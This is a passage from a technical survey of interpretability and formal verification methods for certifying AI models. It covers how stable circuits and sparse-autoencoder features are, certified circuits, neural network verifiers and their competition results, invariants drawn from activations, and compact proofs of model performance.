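| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
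| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. Circuits with different connections could still do the same job, so Mahale checked whether two circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, about as often as two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.015.

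Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size, because some settings give circuits of 10 connections and others give 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, the overall flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits, so circuit discovery does find real structure. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all gave the same claim, but at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The advantage over random circuits held only up to 200 connections, because a larger random circuit touches almost every component of the model and so nearly always yields the same claim.

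Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of defensible combinations that give the commonest claim, and let α be the tolerance. The claim is "filable" if

π* ≥ 1 − α

The study set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% for disagreement, so even the loosest required 80% agreement. The claim reached 41.1% and its vaguest version, which had only two possible statements, reached 72.9%, so both failed.

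The rule is attractive because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analyst is right. But it is lenient, because even when 80% of combinations give the same claim, roughly a third of all pairs of combinations give different claims. It also measures agreement rather than truth, so a filer can pass with an uninformative claim such as "The behaviour depends on some of the model's layers", which would score 100%. The filer also declares which combinations count as defensible. Mahale requires a citation for each option, but a filer could still raise the score by choosing a narrow set of citations.

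This single preprint covers one small model and one task. A repeat on another model, Pythia-160m, is planned but has not been run. More than half of the combinations produced no claim, and the losses were uneven, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the claims. The 73.2% figure also depends on which circuits count as competent work. A third of the claims came from circuits with just 10 connections, and circuits of that size got only about 51% of the examples right. Many analysts would reject such circuits, and the study doesn't show how the figure would change without them. Even so, a filing based on one circuit from one set of choices now needs some evidence that other choices would have led to the same claim.

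### Features and random seeds

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, even when two analysts make all the same choices. Training starts from random numbers generated from a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

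A ReLU SAE, which is trained with a penalty on active features, was more stable than a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

A follow-up suggests that the missing features are mostly the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had a feature with a similar direction in activation space (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. These numbers don't contradict the 30%, since the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

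Removing stable features worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to react to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, while the stable ones more often reacted to phrases or grammatical roles.

Together, the unstable features occupied a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the region of the stable features, and each SAE found nearly the same region, so the unstable features weren't just noise. Two SAEs can describe the same region correctly with different features, much as two surveyors can map the same field with differently rotated grids. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always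 did. The researchers note that this shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

For a certifier, a claim about a whole region may therefore be safer than a claim about one feature in it. The finding that unstable features have little effect is less reassuring, because it is an average over ordinary text. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature for pathogen requests would also rarely be active on ordinary text, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would be stable or unstable.

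More training helps, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The next table shows how many of the reference's features the SAEs trained on less data recovered in Google's Gemma-2-2B, counting a feature only if both its input and output directions matched.

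| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of inputs together.) Reconstruction, by contrast, was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. So a laboratory can't cite good reconstruction as evidence that another team would find the same features. Weaker matches can be misleading too. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the small SAE seemed to react to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart seemed to react to mathematical expressions and code.

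Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on part of it and on all of it will converge to the same features if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same underlying objective, the samples must represent that objective ever more closely, and training must approach the best solution. The fourth condition, which is identifiability itself, is that all the best solutions contain the same features. The theorem shows what an SAE's user has to assume, but it gives no reason to believe that a language model meets the identifiability condition.

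Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single training run. Their classifier uses six easily computed statistics, such as how often a feature is active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher 86.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a classifier that uses only frequency. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

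The classifier worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family. On GPT-2 it scored only 41.4%, worse than chance, until the researchers rescaled the statistics, which raised the score to 77.2%. The researchers also gave all the SAEs their training data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match. A reviewer could use such a classifier to decide which features to examine more closely, but would still have to train more SAEs to confirm stability.

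Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing. An automated method still produced high-scoring descriptions of the features, but the features almost never reappeared under a new seed. A stability check would have revealed a problem with these SAEs that a reader of the descriptions might have missed.

### Certified Circuits

The stability results so far are measurements, but *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrow guarantee. It concerns whether a circuit, such as one for crocodiles, would stay the same if the analyst replaced a few of the example photographs used to find it.

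The method adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for making classifiers robust. A smoothed classifier runs on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, one can prove that no small change to the input would reverse it. Anani and colleagues treat the analyst's dataset as the input:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p_del.
2. Run any circuit discovery method on the examples that remain.
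3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
4. Certify a component as "in" if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is.
5. Abstain on every other component and leave it out of the circuit.

The decisions hold for any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

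r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The formula comes from comparing two datasets that differ by r edits. With probability p_del^r, the random deletions remove every example affected by the edits. The remaining examples are then identical, and so are the circuits. A component's expected share of the votes can therefore differ by at most 1 − p_del^r between the two datasets. If the share is above τ on one dataset, it is above one half on the other whenever τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula.

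With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the division gives 5.67, so r = 5. Five edits can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.54 at worst, which is still a majority, but a sixth could lower it to 0.48.

This argument shows only that the majority stays the same, while the paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that the certified decision itself stays the same. A component whose share fell from 0.95 to 0.54 would keep its majority but lose its certificate, because 0.54 is below τ. Components on which the method abstained have no guarantee, and an edit could push one over the threshold. A second analyst who reran the whole procedure on the edited data could therefore get a somewhat different circuit. The proof in the appendix shows only that a certified component's majority won't flip, and even that holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the program estimates the shares from a sample of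 runs.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small. They measured each circuit's accuracy with the rest of the network switched off. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of circuit and, in brackets, the share of components it kept.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
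| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| GPT-2 Small, finding the right name | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| GPT-2 Small, comparing years | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

The certified circuits were smaller in every test, by up to 80% on a harder version of the task about years. Their accuracy on photographs is difficult to interpret because the experiment tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The certified circuit was right on 94% of images and the model on only 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of them. Such a circuit may be good at detecting crocodiles, but an auditor needs an explanation that reproduces the model's mistakes.

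The guarantees behind these results also vary in strength. All the image results in the table have radius r = 1, so they cover a change to one photograph out of 50. The language results have radii from 8 to 59. The largest comes from deleting 99% of the examples each time, which leaves an average of one prompt from a set of 100.

More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the second analyst uses the same discovery method, metric and way of replacing activations. In Mahale's study, prompt selection had the least influence of the seven settings, and fixing it lowered the flip rate from 73.2% to 73.1%. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses the other choices by running circuit discovery under many configurations, counting how often each connection appears, and sorting the connections into a core, a contingent group and noise. These frequencies carry no guarantee for other configurations, and the tests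 covered only short factual prompts on models with one to two billion parameters.

A certified circuit also does not show whether the model is safe. If a developer certified the refusal circuit in the pathogen example with r = 5, a reviewer would know that changing five of the developer's prompts could not overturn the vote on any certified component. But the model could still give the instructions on the next prompt, and the certificate would remain valid.

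## What neural network verifiers can prove, and invariants drawn from activations

A verifier can prove a claim about a whole set of inputs without explaining how the model works. Verifiers are of limited use on language models because current ones handle only small networks or narrow input sets, and because someone has to write the safety property as a formula. Interpretability research could help with the formula by suggesting conditions on a network's internal state that are precise enough to prove.

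### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ that the output must have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in X with a forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

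Researchers most often study local robustness. For a photograph of a stop sign, the input set X might contain every image whose pixel values differ from the original by at most ε, and the forbidden outputs would be every class other than "stop sign".

Many networks in this field use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A neuron is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check whether a property holds. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

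Reluplex, an exact solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of these combinations. It starts with the linear constraints and temporarily lets the ReLU conditions fail. It then repairs them one at a time, splitting a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs don't work. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case.

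Verification can take much less time in practice than in the worst case. Reluplex's test problems came from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

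### Bounds and branching

Most current verifiers don't begin with the exact problem. They compute bounds that are certain to contain every possible output and check whether the bounds already rule out the forbidden ones. Consider a network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and the claim that y is never more than 1. The claim is true. Up to x = 1 the output equals x, and from there on it equals x − (x − 1) = 1, so the true range is [0, 1].

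The **interval** method takes the least computation. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for each neuron separately. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. These limits are correct but don't prove the claim. As in the x − x example, the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, so it includes the impossible case where the first neuron is 2 and the second is 0.

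**Linear bounds.** A method called CROWN keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each uncertain neuron between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative l to a positive u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the first neuron never receives a negative input, so ReLU(x) = x exactly. For the second, z = x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, which gives λ(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2. Subtracting these from x gives

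x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − λ(x − 1)

With λ = 0, the upper bound is x, which can reach 2. With λ = 1, it is 1 for every x, which proves the claim. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses **branch and bound**, which splits the problem and bounds each part. Splitting at x = 1 fixes the state of the second neuron in each part. When x ≤ 1, the neuron is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x ≥ 1, it is on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the claim with any choice of slope.

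| Method | Bounds on y | Proves y ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | No |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 | [0, 2] | No |
| Linear bounds, λ = 1 | [0, 1] | Yes |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | [0, 1] and [0, 2] | No |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 1 | [0, 1] and [1, 1] | Yes |

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines these steps. It tries optimised linear bounds first and splits neurons if they fail. The β stands for extra variables that carry the conditions of each split into the calculation of the bounds. The program can then process thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU), without solving a separate linear program for each.

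Some other tools enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of all points Gε + c, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of ε varies freely between −1 and 1. Because different neurons can share entries of ε, a zonotope preserves dependencies between them that intervals lose.

Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB before the verifier computes anything. They split the calculation between two GPUs, which halved the peak memory but forced the program to use intervals in some places. On a six-layer network, the resulting bounds were still sound but off by as much as 792, and bounds that loose would rarely prove anything. Splitting only the weight storage gave exactly the same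 bounds as one GPU and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks.

### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition had 30 sets of problems and 553 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
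| ACAS Xu, aircraft turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, filters for chatbot requests | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN, image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

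The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 verification problems it was given. But each of those proofs covers only small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel.

Training can make networks easier to verify, at some loss of accuracy. One new problem set used image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. With changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the corresponding network were 57.2% and 35.5%.

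A certifier also shouldn't assume that "solved" means proved. The competition checks every counterexample by running the network on it, but it has no such check for a claim that a property holds. It penalises a wrong claim only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, one of the entrants, estimates the network's extreme outputs from samples, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It still received full credit for 115 such verdicts on ACAS Xu, which may all be true but remain unproved by SobolBox.

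Rounding also caused problems, as in the work of Szász and colleagues. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance can no longer overturn a proof. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that others can check.

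Vibecheck came second and had no incorrect results in the main track. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write the program over two months. With checkable proofs, a certifier could rely on such a tool without having to trust the code or whoever wrote it.

### Transformers

A transformer is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to attention, which multiplies input-dependent quantities and then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Intervals give loose bounds on such products. For example, if both factors equal t, and t lies between −1 and 1, their product lies in [0, 1], but intervals give [−1, 1]. Earlier work encloses each product between two planes, but the paper says these bounds may still be too loose for real-world models. It describes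 the verification of transformers as "underexplored".

The vision transformers in the competition are small, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The problems allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the problems within the 100-second limit, although the designers had already removed the easiest ones.

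Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had also removed problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" might get the same score. Ladner and colleagues note that this set may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

Text poses a further difficulty because prompts consist of separate tokens, so a verifier can't treat a small change as a continuous range, as it can with images. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, an October 2026 paper, considers the set of all strings up to a given length. A sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every string in this set, so it has no advantage over a tester. The paper recommends input sets with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as all strings that match a formal pattern. In the pathogen example, a developer could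 look inside the model and replace the 20 unknown tokens with a continuous region containing the vectors for all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but this region would be so large that the bounds would probably be useless.

Progress on language models is partial. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a September 2026 paper, computes bounds for attention in early layers of GPT-2. But Ladner and Althoff, who use verifiers to check replacement networks one layer at a time, say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that these tools do not yet scale to the full model.

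### Rules mined from activations

Local robustness is an awkward safety property because it describes only the neighbourhoods of examples that someone has to choose, and an input in use may lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. An alternative is to describe the set of inputs by the activations they produce in the network.

An analyst runs the earlier network with two neurons on x = 0.2, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.8, and notices that the second neuron is on for the last two and that y is 1 both times. These runs suggest, but don't prove, the rule "if the second neuron is on, then y = 1". The proof is that the second neuron is on only if x is greater than 1, and the first neuron is then on too, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The rule holds for every x above 1, including values far outside the range that the analyst tried.

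Gopinath, Converse and colleagues developed this idea in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), using ACAS Xu and networks that recognise handwritten digits. They looked for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network predicts this class", and passed the candidates to a verifier. Fixing whether a neuron is on or off leaves the verifier fewer cases to check, so these rules can be easier to prove than a claim about arbitrary inputs.

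These rules are limited by how many inputs they cover. In the example, the rule applies to only half of the inputs between 0 and 2. Chuqin Geng and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023), mined a typical pattern for each digit and could verify a large region of the input space while covering 84% of the data. The other 16% matched no verified pattern, so the rules did not apply to it. Coverage was still far better than with local robustness, whose verified neighbourhoods contained few unseen test images.

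In a 2024 follow-up, Geng's group looked for the smallest set of neurons that is enough for a proof. A rule with fewer conditions applies to more inputs, so the verified regions grew by orders of magnitude. For networks too large for a verifier, the group also proposed faster methods that estimate which neurons matter. These estimates are useful for interpretability, but they are not proofs.

Such a rule could work well as a condition in a certificate. An operator can check whether an input matches the pattern as the network runs, and if it does, the proof applies. For inputs that don't match, the operator needs a fallback, such as sending the case to a person. An attacker would look for prompts that don't match, and a fallback that triggers on every unusual prompt may be too expensive to use.

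Proving what a network will output also doesn't prove that the output is correct. A rule might guarantee that the network answers "7" whenever a pattern occurs, but a badly drawn 1 could produce the same pattern, and the network would then answer "7" without breaking the rule.

### Validating a whole explanation

Activation patterns describe a single moment in the computation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) ask when a description of the whole computation counts as valid. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs that also underlies bound propagation. An analyst tracks a simpler description of the values, such as "between 0 and 2", instead of the exact values, and checks that each step of the simpler description matches the corresponding step of the program.

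For a mechanistic explanation, the simpler description might be "this activation encodes the list of clauses in the formula". The paper's axioms require the explanation to match the network at each individual step, and also from the input up to each step. They also require that replacing parts of the network with the explanation's version leaves the output nearly unchanged. These requirements are stricter than comparing only final answers, because errors in two steps can't cancel out unnoticed.

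Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a known explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic and to their own explanation of a small transformer that solves a type of logic puzzle. The axioms make precise what an explanation has to satisfy, but they require only approximate agreement, and the researchers tested them on data. This gives average-case evidence rather than a worst-case proof, even though the axioms are linked to program analysis, where a sound description has to cover every run. Compact proofs aim for a stronger result, a guaranteed bound on performance derived from a reverse-engineered mechanism.

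### Invariants by construction

A designer can also build a network so that a property holds whatever the weights are. Ordinary language models already have one such invariant. A mask sets each token's attention to every later token to exactly zero, so changing the seventh token of a prompt cannot affect the activations at the first six. Unlike almost every other result in interpretability, this holds for every prompt and after any amount of further training, provided that nobody removes the mask.

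The same technique could block other flows of information. If the model that decides which tools to use never receives text from web pages, directly or through another component, then no web page can change its decision. But the designer has to check every path. If one layer lets information pass from block A to block B, and the next lets it pass from B to C, then A can influence C even though no layer connects them directly.

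Some designs that sound similar only discourage a flow. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, divides each text into blocks of related words and adds a penalty to the training objective when attention crosses between blocks:

L_total = L_LM + λ · L_locality

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the recommended version, λ rises steeply from almost zero in the early layers to 1 in the last. Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2 Small in this way on his own book about artificial superintelligence. The model predicted text almost as well as one without the penalty, with a perplexity of 7.87 compared with 7.57 (lower is better).

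By the paper's measure, however, only about 19% of the model's attention conformed to the blocks, compared with 12% without the penalty. Applying the full penalty in every layer raised the share to 51% and the perplexity to 9.27. In one example sentence, 58% of the final full stop's attention in the last layer went to "The neural network", which was in a different block. Diederich accepts this and describes the blocks as guidance rather than rigid constraints.

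The difference between a penalty and a hard mask is decisive for a certificate. Softmax gives a positive weight to every token with a finite score, so a penalty can make a flow small but not impossible. An auditor would have to test on samples to measure how small it is. With a hard mask, the auditor can read the guarantee from the code, but Diederich's experiments don't test a hard mask.

Even a strict invariant of this kind limits only what can influence an output. If the user's own prompt asks for pathogen instructions, the mask does not prevent the model from giving them.

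### The specification problem

All of these methods need a precisely defined property, and the properties that matter most for language models have no precise definition. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, says there is no single concise definition of safety. Some participants took safety to mean that a system stays within safe states, some that it resists adversaries, and some that people can understand and trust it. They agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs care.

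The report also notes that formal verification often cannot handle "semantic" properties, because these usually have no analytical form. Unlike a car's speed, the harm in a chatbot's advice is not a number that a formula can use. Deception is even harder to specify because, on most accounts, it requires that the speaker believes one thing and wants the listener to believe another. A specification would therefore need formal definitions of belief and intention for a neural network.

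One solution is to verify a substitute. The safeNLP problems in the competition come from two datasets, one about chatbots that should admit to being machines and one about harmful medical advice. The designers took sentences that a filter should recognise, produced variations with the same meaning, and converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variations of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

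These results fully answer a precise question, but that question is only indirectly about harmful medical advice. A box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated. It also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that converts the sentences into numbers or the chatbot that would give the advice.

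Interpretability offers a different substitute, since a probe or a feature is a formula over activations. A verifier could in principle prove, for a set of inputs, that the model refuses whenever the score of a "pathogen" probe is above a threshold. But the model could meet that specification and still answer requests that the probe misses, so the proof's value would depend on how reliably the probe detects the requests that the model should refuse.

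Proving a property of the activations can still be worthwhile. The workshop report says a model should count as unsafe if it gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. A property of the activations might express that requirement, which no property of the output alone can do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Proving something about a network's outputs is not the same as proving something about their effects. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, that tries to cover both with three components:

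1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A probabilistic guarantee then has the form "if the world model is right, the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most ε".

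In their DNA synthesizer example, a developer needs little more than a description of the machine and its software to prove that the machine never makes a sequence on a given list. Proving that nobody can use its products to create a pathogen is much harder, because the world model would have to predict what unlisted sequences do in living cells and whether a customer could combine several harmless-looking orders.

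Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the framework can do less than claimed against threats of this second kind. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the model behind it is accurate, which nobody can prove. He thinks no sufficiently accurate model is in prospect for the threats that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens. Even with such a model, a proof about a real situation would need measurements of its starting conditions that nobody can take. He also doubts that AI will help build these models soon enough to matter.

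The first point is already part of the framework, because its guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model. Engineers who certify aircraft also rely on models that they can't prove correct. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail required depends on the specification and on where the system is used. A model can also be deliberately conservative. A verifier can use an upper bound on a neuron's output instead of the exact value, and a proof about a bridge can likewise assume that every lorry weighs as much as the heaviest one.

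This is a good answer for systems with limited and well-understood effects, and Dickson's objections are weak against a proof that a machine never makes a listed sequence. It works less well for a general chatbot, whose effects depend on what its users do. A cautious model would have to include users who misuse almost any technical answer, and a system that met the specification under that model would have to refuse to give most technical answers.

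## Proving a performance bound from a reverse-engineered mechanism

A verifier needs a network's weights but no explanation of how the network works. A compact proof uses such an explanation to skip most of the calculation a proof would otherwise require. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on a deliberately simple network in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, to learn first whether formal reasoning could do better than trying every input.

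### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of the inputs right.

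The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they received. On the input (12, 50, 3, 45), 50 gets about 480 times as much attention as 45, so the network outputs 50. On (12, 50, 3, 49), 50 gets only about 3.4 times as much as 49, so the decision is closer.

Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of about 0.01% of inputs. The answer depends little on the order of the numbers or on the direct path that carries the last number to the output, bypassing the attention head. When the researchers removed the influence of order on attention, average accuracy was 99.93%.

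### The theorem and its proof

The theorems all have the same form:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

M is the network, t is an input drawn from a distribution D, l is the correct answer and f is a score. In this experiment, every input is equally likely, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem therefore means that the network's accuracy is at least b. In the pathogen example, f could be 1 whenever the judge does not flag the model's answer.

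A proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and outputs b. The argument shows that b is never higher than the true score for any network with this architecture. Researchers write the argument only once, and running the program on a particular network completes the proof. If the explanation doesn't fit that network, the bound is still valid but low. A developer who retrains the network can get a new bound by running the program again.

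Gross and colleagues' argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program and the network both round. They did not bound the resulting difference, though they expect existing methods can. Szász and colleagues showed, for verifiers, that a proof about the idealised network can fail for the network that actually runs.

### Pessimal ablation

In a causal experiment, a researcher replaces the unexplained parts of a network with an average or with values from random inputs. A proof has to cover the worst case, so it uses what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation, which sets every unexplained part to whichever of its possible values lowers performance the most.

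For example, suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 points over the next-highest answer, and the unexplained parts can shift this lead by up to 3 points either way. The right answer is then at least 2 points ahead, so the proof counts the input as correct. If the explained lead were only 2, the worst case would be −1, and the proof would have to count the input as wrong, even if the unexplained parts actually shifted the lead by only 0.1 on that input.

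A proof can therefore miss inputs that the network gets right, but it never counts one that the network gets wrong. So besides bounding average performance, the proof guarantees that the network is right on every input in a definite set, namely the inputs it counts.

### Why three different numbers are enough

The most useful proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of tokens (64 here). It relies on attention computing a weighted average.

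Take the input (50, 10, 30, 20) and ignore the order of the numbers for now. Let w be some wrong answer. For each number i in the input, let gᵢ be how far it favours w over 50, including the fixed contribution of the direct path, and let sᵢ be its attention score. Its share of the attention is e^sᵢ divided by a positive total, so w beats 50 only if

Σ e^sᵢ gᵢ > 0

Each number adds its own term to this sum. Suppose that for one w, the terms are −1,000 for 50, −2 for 20, +1 for 10 and +4 for 30. The sum is −997. If we replace the 10 with a second 30, the sum rises to −994, which is worse for the right answer. So if 50 beats w on (50, 30, 30, 20), it must also beat w on (50, 10, 30, 20). For a different w, the term for 10 might be larger than the term for 30, so the proof also checks (50, 10, 10, 20). If the network is right on both simpler inputs, it is right on the original one.

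The program therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose them. The full proof accounts for order by assuming the worst order each time. The researchers could assume this without weakening the bound too much because they had found that order hardly matters to these networks.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly as inputs get longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that trying every input would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. They estimate from samples that the true accuracy is 99.5%.

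### What a shorter proof gives up

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives averages for the main types, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Quadratic for the attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
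| Quadratic for the attention scores and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

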